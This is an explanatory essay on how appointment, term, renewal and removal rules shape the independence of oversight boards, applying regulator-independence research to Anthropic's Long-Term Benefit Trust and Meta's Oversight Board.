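# How trustee selection, term length and renewal rules affect the independence of oversight boards

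## Which rules decide whether an oversight board is independent?

An oversight board is a body of any legal form that checks a company from outside its management. Some technology companies have created their own. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*), while other boards only advise.

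A company that sets up a board to check its own conduct has to find the first members, because nobody else can do so before the board exists. It can pick them itself or pick the people who will. Either way, the company influences who will judge it.

On paper, the rules on appointment, term, renewal and removal determine whether that early influence fades or lasts. A member who holds a seat for seven years and never again needs the company's goodwill depends on it less than one whose seat the company can decline to renew every two years. Whether the rules also change how members behave is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from governments, which have long appointed regulators and had a say in choosing the auditors who check their own spending.

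### Trusts, trustees and directors

A company's own board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, but a company's charter can give the holders of a special class of share the right to elect a certain number of them.

The holder can be a trust, in which people called trustees hold property for a stated purpose or for someone else's benefit. A governance trust holds a legal power over a company, such as electing directors, and must use it for the trust's stated purpose and not for profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, gave its "Class T" stock to a trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the five trustees can now appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Trustees in such an arrangement do not run the company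 or sit on its board, but they elect directors, who can replace the chief executive. If the chief executive has a say in who becomes a trustee, he or she indirectly influences who those directors are.

A board's independence is separate from its power. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, by the political scientists Hanretty and Koop, points out that a regulator may have few powers and use them independently, or have many and use them exactly as politicians want. Similarly, a trust's power to elect most of a company's directors does not by itself make its trustees independent.

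### One seat from nomination to departure

If an AI company draws up the list of candidates for a seat on the board that oversees it, the company can keep critics off the board by leaving them off the list, even if someone else makes the final choice. This is harder when the process is public. In Paraguay, the Senate publicly proposes a shortlist for the head of the national audit office, and the other chamber elects from that list by recorded vote in open session (OECD/IDI, *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions*, 2026). This study of public auditors relies mostly on interviews and perception surveys, so it is better at showing where auditors face pressure than how often that pressure changes an audit.

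The next step is to screen candidates for competence and conflicts of interest, which protects the board from people with a financial stake in the company. But a company that helps define "relevant experience" could define it as experience of working with companies like itself. The pool of eligible candidates would then be more sympathetic to the company, even if no one had deliberately selected sympathetic people. OECD/IDI recommend that those who appoint public auditors publish the selection criteria and explain their final decision.

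The company may also have a right to be consulted or to object. Anthropic says its existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Consultation gives a company little formal power, since those who choose can ignore its objections, and its influence in practice depends on whether they ever do. A veto is stronger, and the company may never need to use it, because people tend not to nominate someone they expect it to reject.

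Someone then uses the appointing power, the legal right to fill the seat. Several heads of national audit offices told OECD/IDI that appointing authorities may afterwards tacitly expect loyalty from the people they appoint. Written rules don't create this expectation, but they can weaken it. For example, if an appointment requires a two-thirds vote, the new member owes the seat to several factions.

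Short or flexible terms give a sitting member reason to think about early replacement. If all terms end together, anyone with influence over appointments can remake the whole board at once. OECD/IDI describe audit bodies where simultaneous renewal opened the way to bargaining over quotas. The European Court of Auditors, whose 27 members serve six-year terms, avoided this by giving its first members terms of different lengths, so that later terms would be staggered, meaning they would not all end at the same time.

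A renewable term gives whoever controls renewal influence over board members. Members who want another term have a reason to avoid giving offence, even if the company says nothing about renewal. New Zealand removes this influence by appointing its Auditor-General for a single seven-year term.

The power to remove members before their terms end lets an appointer pressure them more directly. A for-cause removal rule takes away most of this power by permitting dismissal only for listed reasons, such as misconduct, and never for a member's decisions. The listed reasons have to be specific, because vague ones let an appointer threaten dismissal informally without ever having to defend it.

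A company can also benefit from leaving a seat empty. If it must agree to a successor and faces no deadline, it can shrink the board by delaying, and a board without a quorum cannot make decisions. A self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members elect their own successors, does not have to wait for the company, but it may reproduce its first members' leanings.

A board member who hopes for a later job or consulting contract with the overseen company has a reason to please it while in office, even if the term is non-renewable. A cooling-off period, during which a former member may not work for the company, weakens this incentive. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, list frequent movement through this "revolving door" among the signs for judging how independent a regulator is in practice, both from politicians and from the industry it regulates.

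These openings can compound each other. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) gives the example of an election that coincides with a jump in oil prices and a change at the head of an agency. A corporate equivalent might be a seat falling vacant just as the board is deciding whether to object to a valuable product.

Pay, access to information and control of the budget can also be used to influence a board. OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) treats budgets, staffing and the selection of board members as points where undue pressure can enter. Pay, information and budgets affect whoever is serving on the board, while the rules above determine who serves and for how long.

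### Scoring the written rules

Formal independence is the protection that written rules give a board. Actual independence is whether the board decides against the company it oversees when its mandate calls for that. Formal independence is much easier to measure because a researcher can score a statute by reading it.

The best-known scheme for regulators is an index by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scores five dimensions from 0 to 1 and averages them, so each has a weight of 0.20. They are the status of the agency's head, the status of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. The head and the board members are each scored on six items, of which four concern the life of a seat:

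| Rule | Scores |
|---|---|
| Length of term | No fixed term 0; under four years or at the appointer's discretion 0.20; four years 0.40; five years 0.60; six to eight years 0.80; over eight years 1 |
| Who appoints the head | One or two ministers 0; the government collectively 0.25; parliament 0.50; a complex mix of parliament and government 0.75; the agency's management board 1 |
| Dismissal | At the appointer's discretion 0; no specific provision 0.33; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67; impossible 1 |
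| Renewal | More than once 0; once 0.50; not at all 1 |

The other two items are whether the person may hold another government office and whether the law makes independence a requirement for appointment.

An agency head whom a single minister appoints for four years, may reappoint without limit and may dismiss at will scores 0.40 for term length, 0 for renewal and 0 for dismissal. With a single seven-year term and dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, those scores rise to 0.80, 1 and 0.67. If the six items on the head's status count equally, the whole index rises by only about 0.07, because the head's status is one of five dimensions. An agency can therefore have a respectable total even when the minister can dismiss its head at will.

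Gilardi applied the index to 106 cases in seventeen West European countries and seven sectors. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself.

The weights are a matter of judgement, which Hanretty and Koop tried to replace with data from a survey of 175 agencies worldwide. They used a statistical method from educational testing, where a good question is one that strong candidates answer correctly more often than weak ones. If weak candidates do better on a question, it must be measuring something else. By this test, the length of board members' terms was the most informative item. The item on who makes the appointment failed, because agencies whose heads or board members were appointed by the executive tended, if anything, to have more of the other protections. Hanretty and Koop therefore dropped it from their scale.

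The test shows only which rules tend to occur together in law. The method of appointment might still affect actual independence, as Hanretty and Koop suggest. Perhaps lawmakers who let a minister choose the regulator feel obliged to protect the regulator afterwards.

### Whether behaviour follows the rules

Hanretty and Koop (2012) then compared rules with practice in *Shall the law set them free?*, using the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in seventeen West European countries. They had no direct record of political interference, so they combined two indirect measures, the share of changes of government followed by a new agency head within six months and the overall rate of turnover among heads. An agency whose head is replaced whenever the government changes is probably not very independent of politicians.

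In the cases behind these numbers, governments rarely dismissed anyone outright. Far more often they declined to reappoint someone, as happened to Abel Mateus, chairman of Portugal's competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities.

With other factors held constant, agencies with stronger formal protection were more independent in practice, but Hanretty and Koop call the effect "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The strength of the rule of law mattered most. Hanretty and Koop calculate that for the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to match Norway's rule of law and also give the agency some of the strongest formal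 protection in the sample.

Even the modest effect is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the relationship appeared only after adjustment for differences between countries. With a window of nine or twelve months instead of six, the result was no longer statistically significant. Long tenure is also ambiguous, since a head may last because nobody can remove her or because she never displeases anyone. Hanretty and Koop found little evidence of subservience among the longest-serving heads, but they were still measuring the heads' careers rather than their decisions.

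Researchers who assessed agencies more directly found a looser connection between formal independence and independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 regulators in which formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The Swedish competition authority was more independent in practice than on paper, while the Dutch telecoms regulator was less so. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. OECD/IDI asked 50 public audit institutions what interfered with their independence and what strengthened it. Legal factors made up 57% of the answers about interference, while informal factors such as relationships and reputation made up 58% of the answers about what strengthened independence.

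These findings apply imperfectly to companies. The politicians in these studies appoint the regulator but are not usually the ones it regulates, whereas a company that picks its own overseer does the appointing and is also overseen, which ought to increase the pressure on the overseer. The rule of law probably matters for companies too, since a trustee's protection against removal does little if nobody would go to court to enforce it. Hanretty and Koop point out that formal rules have a practical advantage, because a legislator can rewrite an agency's statute but can't simply decide to improve a country's rule of law. Much the same is true of a company drafting a charter.

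### The case for being able to replace an overseer

A board that nobody can replace may become unaccountable or idle. People who delegate a task normally keep some control over whoever does it, in case that person shirks or pursues private aims, and Gilardi observes that independent agencies are a deliberate exception. Even a diligent and honest board may be wrong. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent both on paper and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and substantial powers, but it was still publicly blamed for "light-touch" regulation and for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008. With a small board, the risk depends more on the individual members. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that selecting five people to oversee decisions as consequential as Anthropic's is "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

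Gilardi's index counts accountability against independence. On one item, an agency gets full marks if it has no duty to report to parliament and zero if it is fully accountable to parliament. But when Hanretty and Koop checked this item against their survey, they found that agencies with heavier reporting duties to the legislature tended to have more formal protection. Lawmakers seem to have thought that an agency can explain itself in public without coming under anyone's control. OECD/IDI likewise hold auditors to high standards of transparency while recommending that their heads serve a single term.

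Reporting does not remove a bad overseer, however. For-cause removal covers corrupt members but usually not lazy or mistaken ones. A fixed term eventually removes them all, but seven years is a long time to wait if the board is failing. The alternative is to let someone other than the overseen company replace members, as a legislature can replace a public auditor. The company then lacks the power to replace its overseers, provided it has no influence over whoever holds that power.

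## How are the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chosen, renewed and removed?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors, which makes the trust a self-perpetuating board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Anthropic's board of directors picked the first five trustees in 2023, but the company has had little formal say over appointments since then. Its founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. In August 2026, a sitting trustee left to take a senior job at the company.

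Anthropic created the trust because it thought its legal form did too little to protect the public. It is a public benefit corporation, a kind of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic explains that these directors are directly accountable only to shareholders. A director who neglected the public would keep the seat as long as shareholders were satisfied. The trust lets people with no financial stake in the company choose some of its directors.

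In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the law professor John Morley and his co-authors described the original design. The trustees' Class T shares would let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Trustees must use this power so that the company pursues both profit and its mission. This duty is broader than safety, so a trustee who votes for a commercially minded director has not necessarily breached it.

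### How someone becomes a trustee

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the rules in the final prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The trust has five seats, which the sitting trustees fill by majority vote after giving advance notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board.

Advance notice lets the committee object before a new trustee joins, but doesn't let it reject anyone. Trustees who hear a strong objection may still look for someone else. Before the IPO, Anthropic said that trustees chose new colleagues "in consultation with" the company, so the notice rule may only formalise existing consultation.

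Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the people who receive this notice. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group can elect most of the directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the IPO filing, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power, which was meant to limit management's influence, therefore legally allows an executive to hear about new trustees before their election.

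I would expect the trustees' advisory work to matter more than this committee seat.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that his judgment "will make us better" at responding to AI's effects on workers and economies. Press releases are always polite, so the quotation is weak evidence, but it describes an adviser more than someone who checks management's power. Trustees who expect to work closely with management have some reason to recruit people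 who will get along with its members.

Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public in October, calls them "financially disinterested". A trustee who owned shares would have a personal reason to avoid any decision that might lower the share price, and that reason would be stronger now that the shares trade every day.

### Terms of one year

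On Gilardi's index for state regulators, a one-year term would score 0.20 out of 1 for length, and unlimited renewal would score 0. The method of appointment would score 1 or close to it, because the nearest match on his scale is an agency whose own management board chooses its head.

The zero for renewal probably makes the trust look less independent than it is. In most of the agencies Gilardi scored, politicians controlled reappointment, whereas an Anthropic trustee who wants another term has to satisfy the other trustees. The company's wishes matter only as far as the other trustees share them or defer to them.

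The danger is that two trustees could decide an appointment or a renewal whenever the trust is down to three members, if a majority means a majority of the trustees in office. A trustee who often disagreed with the other two could lose the seat within a year, and nobody would have to give a reason. The rules on early removal also matter less than they would for a seven-year term, because colleagues who want a trustee gone can wait for the term to end. Press coverage of the filing has focused on voting power, with much less on the grounds for early removal or trustees' pay.

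There is a reasonable case for short terms. Anthropic sometimes describes the trust as an experiment, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch. An experiment needs a way to correct mistakes, and a yearly vote lets the trustees decline to renew an idle or unsuitable colleague's term without having to prove misconduct. People with demanding jobs can also accept a one-year commitment more easily. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.

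A trustee may need most of a year to learn how an AI company works and which of its claims to question. If trustees leave soon afterwards, the trust has to rely on management's account of past decisions. Part-time trustees also have to spend more time finding replacements, which leaves less for oversight. The evidence on whether renewable terms make overseers more compliant comes from courts, regulators and auditors rather than from the trust.

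### Who has served

The trust has had nine members since 2023. The table gives each arrival and departure, with the number of seats filled afterwards.

| Date | Change | Trustees | Vacant seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board appoints Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 1 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 2 |
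| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 | 1 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson finish their terms | 3 | 2 |
| June or July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 | 1 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 2 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 | 1 |

The date of Bernanke's arrival is uncertain. Kahn gives July, while *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives June. The last vacancy was still open when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

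Going by these dates, the trust has not had a full set of trustees since December 2023, and for more than half the time since then it has had only three. The first replacement, Fontaine, arrived about eighteen months after Matheny left. The trustees do not need the company's agreement to choose replacements, so the company did not cause these delays by withholding it. The trustees may have been selective, busy, or short of candidates willing to give up any financial interest in Anthropic.

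Most of the turnover had causes other than the one-year term. Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts of interest with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he led. Christiano left to head AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Cuéllar left to join Anthropic. A longer term would probably not have kept any of them. Only Bahl and Robinson left at the end of a term. Anthropic said they were concluding their terms, but outsiders cannot tell from that wording whether either trustee declined another year or was not reappointed.

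The trust has lost experience, whatever the cause. When Stubbs joined, Shah was the only trustee who had served for more than a year and a half, and the only one left of the five whom Anthropic's board had chosen. The company's direct influence over membership has therefore nearly disappeared, although those of the original five who were still serving chose the next trustees.

The trustees' expertise has also changed. Anthropic says it wants trustees with experience of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was a prominent AI safety researcher, and none of the four people who have joined since he left made a career in that field. Fontaine works on national security, Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs is an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust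 looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees with little technical background can still choose capable directors but may find it harder to judge management's claims about a model's safety.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In that time the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, which gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time.

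Such a move can have an innocent explanation, since Cuéllar is a lawyer with long experience of public institutions and so an obvious candidate for a job in global affairs. He also gave up his seat as a trustee to take the job. Nothing in Kahn's report suggests that the prospect of the job affected how Cuéllar acted as a trustee.

Still, someone discussing a job with a company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and trustees help elect the directors who can dismiss those managers. The other trustees have also now seen that a seat on the trust can lead to an executive post. Trustees cannot hold a stake in Anthropic while they serve, but an executive's pay can more than make up for that later. This gives trustees a reason to please managers even if the company never mentions a job to anyone.

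A cooling-off period would weaken this incentive. Cuéllar moved straight from one role to the other, so either no such rule applied to him or someone waived it. Anthropic does attach conditions to its employees' later jobs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor. A rule about trustees' later jobs would be no harder to write, though it might deter some candidates.

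### What the trust controls

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three. Trustees have no direct say over whether Anthropic releases a model, but they can replace any of their four directors who approves a release the trustees think is reckless.

Zinner notes that the election for one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval comes from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

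The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. Narasimhan joined in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May. The trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, but the trust itself was short of trustees for part of that period.

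Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a company decision directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article by Theo Francis of *The Wall Street Journal* published in German by Bilanz, describes a power to block important decisions. But loops found a weaker right in the charter, to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. On that reading, trustees who object have to act through the directors they elected, so notice is useful only if it gives the trustees enough time to persuade or replace those directors.

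### Who can overrule or end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share of votes would rise as the trust gained more board seats. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described this power as a way for a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust. loops found no such provision in the charter, only one for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock with the trust's agreement. loops therefore inferred that the power to end the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

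Anthropic's IPO changed who holds the votes. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders. Anthropic now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote |
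| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Lichtenberg explains that Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues, so the founders can sell or give away nearly all their stock and keep control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, and the public's majority decides. When most of the founders do agree, they win any general vote that needs a simple majority, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

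The founders can use these votes to choose three directors, but not the trust's four, who form a majority. To get around that majority, they would have to overrule the trust itself, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that they can do this together with the employees. His summary does not give the proportion of employees who would have to agree. A bare majority might follow a popular chief executive in a dispute, but if nearly all employees had to agree, a small group of worried staff could protect the trustees.

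Outside investors have lost most of their influence. Amazon and Google are two of the largest holders, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock by Zinner's account, but their Class N shares have no general vote. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree. Investors who wanted a more profitable and less cautious company could once have hoped to assemble a supermajority against the trust, but they now have no obvious way to do so without the founders.

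This protects the trust from financial pressure but leaves it exposed to the people it is supposed to check. Two of the seven founders are Anthropic's chief executive and its president, and the employees work for them. If the trustees tried to replace the chief executive over a safety dispute, he would help decide how the founders voted on whether to overrule the trustees.

There is a case for this arrangement, because someone must be able to correct the trust if its handful of members are captured or wrong. Founders who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity may care more about the mission than fund managers would, and employees may know more than anyone else about the risks of a particular model. Requiring both groups to agree is a stronger safeguard than leaving the decision to the founders. But many employees own shares or hope to, and it is hard to know how they would vote if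 the trustees delayed a valuable product.

The balance should shift towards the trust if the founders leave. Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's Class T share does not expire. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The filing also covers the case where the Class T share reaches someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose.

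### The charge that the trust is powerless

The 2024 post on AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had given the public little reason to rely on the trust. The company had not published the trust's terms, and shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it by a process whose details were unclear. At the time the trust had three members, and Anthropic's board had four, including Dario and Daniela Amodei.

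The company has largely kept its promise on board seats. It had said that the trust would elect a majority of directors by September 2027, and it announced that majority in April 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who revisited the criticism as the IPO approached, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority. Kreps's resignation the following month supports his caution, since a right to elect four directors is worth less while one of the seats is empty.

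In early October 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined. The voting agreement could in theory have committed the trustees to appoint directors in particular ways, and outsiders could not check whether it did. loops argued that a company with a public mission owes the public an account of who controls it. On 22 October, Francis still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

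Four days later, Anthropic publicly filed the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 to its S-1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Rijo notes that the company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts in the same filing. Publishing the agreement resolves the complaint that outsiders could not read the trust's terms, although Anthropic did so three years after the trust began and just before investors had to decide whether to buy shares.

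In 2024 the worry was that shareholders in general, including large technology companies with money at stake, could overrule the trustees. The worry now is mainly about the founders and employees, who are less likely to act for purely financial reasons but much more likely to be in a dispute with the trustees.

Another complaint in the post was that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. No legal document can fully prove that it could. The clearest test would be a public conflict in which the trustees removed a director against management's wishes and the founders and employees had to decide whether to let the decision stand.

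## Did Meta's Oversight Board become independent when Meta stopped choosing its members?

Meta's Oversight Board became only partly independent when Meta stopped choosing its members. Since 2023, the board's members have picked new members without the company's help. But a group of trustees must approve each new member, and Meta still appoints the trustees. By December 2025, amendments had also lengthened the periods in which Meta can tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason.

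Users who have lost an appeal over a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can ask the board to review it. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post within seven days, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to respond publicly within 60 days, so even independent members cannot make Meta change the rule under which it removed a post.

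### Members and trustees

The Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025 separate the people who judge content from the people who run the organisation. Members decide cases, usually in panels of five. Trustees look after the money Meta has given, formally appoint members and can dismiss them for misconduct. They also approve the annual budget together with the co-chairs, the three to five members who lead the board. Trustees may not interfere in content decisions.

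The trustees act for the Oversight Board Trust, which Facebook (now Meta) set up in Delaware in October 2019. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it does not elect any of the company's directors, so it is not a governance trust.

| Rule | Members | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11 to 40 | 3 to 6 |
| Who chooses them | Existing members, with the trustees' approval | Meta |
| Length of term | Three years | Two years, then three |
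| Limit on service | Nine years | None |
| Renewal | Trustees approve those who have fulfilled their contracts | Automatic unless Meta tells the trustee to resign |
| Early removal | By the trustees, for breaking the code of conduct | By the other trustees for any reason; by Meta for any reason in set periods, or after a formal accusation of serious misconduct |

### How Meta withdrew from choosing members

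Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta selected the first co-chairs, and Meta and the co-chairs then jointly selected the other first members. After that, a committee of board members was to find candidates, although Meta and the public could still suggest names.

In spring 2023, the Oversight Board announced that Meta was withdrawing from the selection of members. Meta's last involvement was in two appointments already under way. Until then, members had sole responsibility only for replacing colleagues who resigned. The Board also announced that 17 members appointed in 2020, including three co-chairs, had begun second terms on 1 April.

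Today a membership committee interviews candidates and draws up a list. The whole board votes on each name, and the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject anyone who wins a majority. The bylaws set no criteria for rejecting a candidate, so the trustees effectively have a veto.

Meta also keeps a say in who is eligible. The board's code of conduct disqualifies anyone who works for Meta or is on the opposing side of a lawsuit against it. Members must disclose a job with an advocacy group that regularly comments on Meta's policies, as well as any association that might compromise their ability "to uphold the values of Meta". The trustees then decide how to respond to the disclosure. Any change to these conditions needs Meta's consent, which it may not unreasonably withhold. Keeping litigants off a body that judges the company's decisions is reasonable, but the same rules may exclude some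 of the people who know most about Meta's failings.

### What protects a member

The charter forbids the trustees to remove a member for decisions about content or to make pay depend on how cases turn out. Appointments are staggered. The board does not publish the names of panel members, which makes it hard for outsiders to blame any one of them for a ruling.

The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, but the code is broad. Its grounds for disqualification include anything that "creates a reputational risk to the board or its mission", which could apply to an outspoken member as well as a corrupt one.

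Twice a year, the membership committee sends the trustees a list of members who want another term. The bylaws promise automatic approval for those who have fulfilled their contracts. However, the trust agreement, which overrides the bylaws where the two conflict, allows the managers of the trust's operating company to refuse a member another term if the trustees consent. The managers are the trustees themselves, so the consent requirement adds no real check.

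No founding member appears to have lost a seat this way in 2023. Facebook announced 20 members in 2020. Pamela Karlan left in 2021 for the US Justice Department, Jamal Greene, a co-chair, left in January 2023, and Maina Kiai stepped down that year to focus on other projects. The other 17 received second terms, and Meta took no part in the renewals.

### How Meta appoints and removes trustees

Trustees are much less secure than members. The trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2025), as amended that December, lets Meta appoint all of them. Meta must fill seats if fewer than three trustees remain, but it can leave the other three seats empty indefinitely. If there are fewer than three trustees for 90 days, a trustee can ask a court to appoint someone. Meta also names the chair, whose vote breaks ties, and can take away that title only if a majority of trustees agree.

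A trustee's new term begins automatically unless Meta tells the trustee to resign, which it can do "with or without cause" in the last six months of any term. It can also do so early in a second or later term. The published text is garbled where it gives the length of this early period, but the December 2025 amendment apparently extended it from six months to twelve.

Meta cannot dismiss a new trustee at will during the first 18 months of a two-year term. It can do so at any point in the next 18 months, which cover the last six months of that term and the first year of the next. This cycle repeats, so Meta can dismiss long-serving trustees at will during about half of their service. Under the agreement attached to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta could do this during only six months of each three-year term, or a sixth of the time.

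Trustees earn $200,000 a year and the chair earns $220,000, both adjusted for inflation since 2019. Another three-year term is therefore worth more than $600,000.

Meta may also remove a trustee at any time if someone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain crimes. Anyone in any country can file the complaint, and Meta does not need a court to uphold it before acting.

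Some of the changes since 2023 gave the trustees more control. The earlier agreement let the trust's corporate trustee, the financial institution that holds its money, remove an individual trustee with the others' consent. A majority of the individual trustees can now remove a trustee themselves. The maximum number of trustees also fell from eleven to six, though only six were serving in 2023.

The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists the same six people who were trustees in August 2023. Meta could have replaced them since then but has kept them all, perhaps because it respects their independence or because they have given it no reason to object. The trustees include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School, whose careers do not depend on Meta's approval.

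### What still needs Meta's consent

The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement or the charter, to merge or close the company that employs the board's staff, to transfer the trust's assets to another trust, or to move the trust out of Delaware. They also need its approval for the investment plan and for any exemption from the rules on trustees' conflicts of interest. But Meta has no say in the annual budget, and the trustees can appoint a member without asking it.

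Meta cannot rewrite the documents alone either. A change to the charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members. But the trust agreement overrides the charter and can be changed without the members' agreement, so Meta and compliant trustees could use it to weaken the members' protection. The trustees would first have to judge that the change served the trust's purpose, which includes protecting the board's independent decisions.

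There is a case for leaving Meta some control, because this kind of trust has no beneficiaries with a personal interest in watching the trustees, and Meta pays for the board and wants its money well spent. But Meta can dismiss a trustee without cause during half of the trustee's time in office, which goes well beyond the trust agreement's description of Meta's remaining powers as a way to protect the trust's purpose in exceptional circumstances. A for-cause removal rule would give Meta less influence over the trustees.

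### How Meta funds the board

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take back what it has given, so it cannot respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting off that year's funding.

Meta's commitment to future funding is much weaker. Under the bylaws, Meta funds the trust upfront for at least six years, but the bylaws do not give a start date. If the six years ran from the trust's creation, they ended in October 2025. The trust agreement does not oblige anyone to contribute more, except that Meta must cover certain insurance premiums if the trust cannot. The trustees can recommend further funding, but Meta can refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion".

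The board therefore becomes more dependent on Meta as the trust's money runs out. Neither the bylaws nor the trust agreement shows how much was left in late 2026. When the trustees need more, they will have to ask Meta, which also decides whether they keep their seats.

### Decisions before and after 2023

Members Meta had helped choose often ruled against the company. By its own count, the board overturned Meta in 14 of its 20 decisions in 2021. In December 2022, a few months before Meta withdrew from selection, the board criticised cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. The board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to meet Meta's commitments on human rights.

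In 2023, the board overturned Meta in roughly nine out of ten of its more than 50 decisions. The high rate may not mean that members became tougher once Meta stopped choosing them, because the board had also begun to issue summary decisions. These are short rulings on posts where Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself, so counting them as overturned decisions raises the rate.

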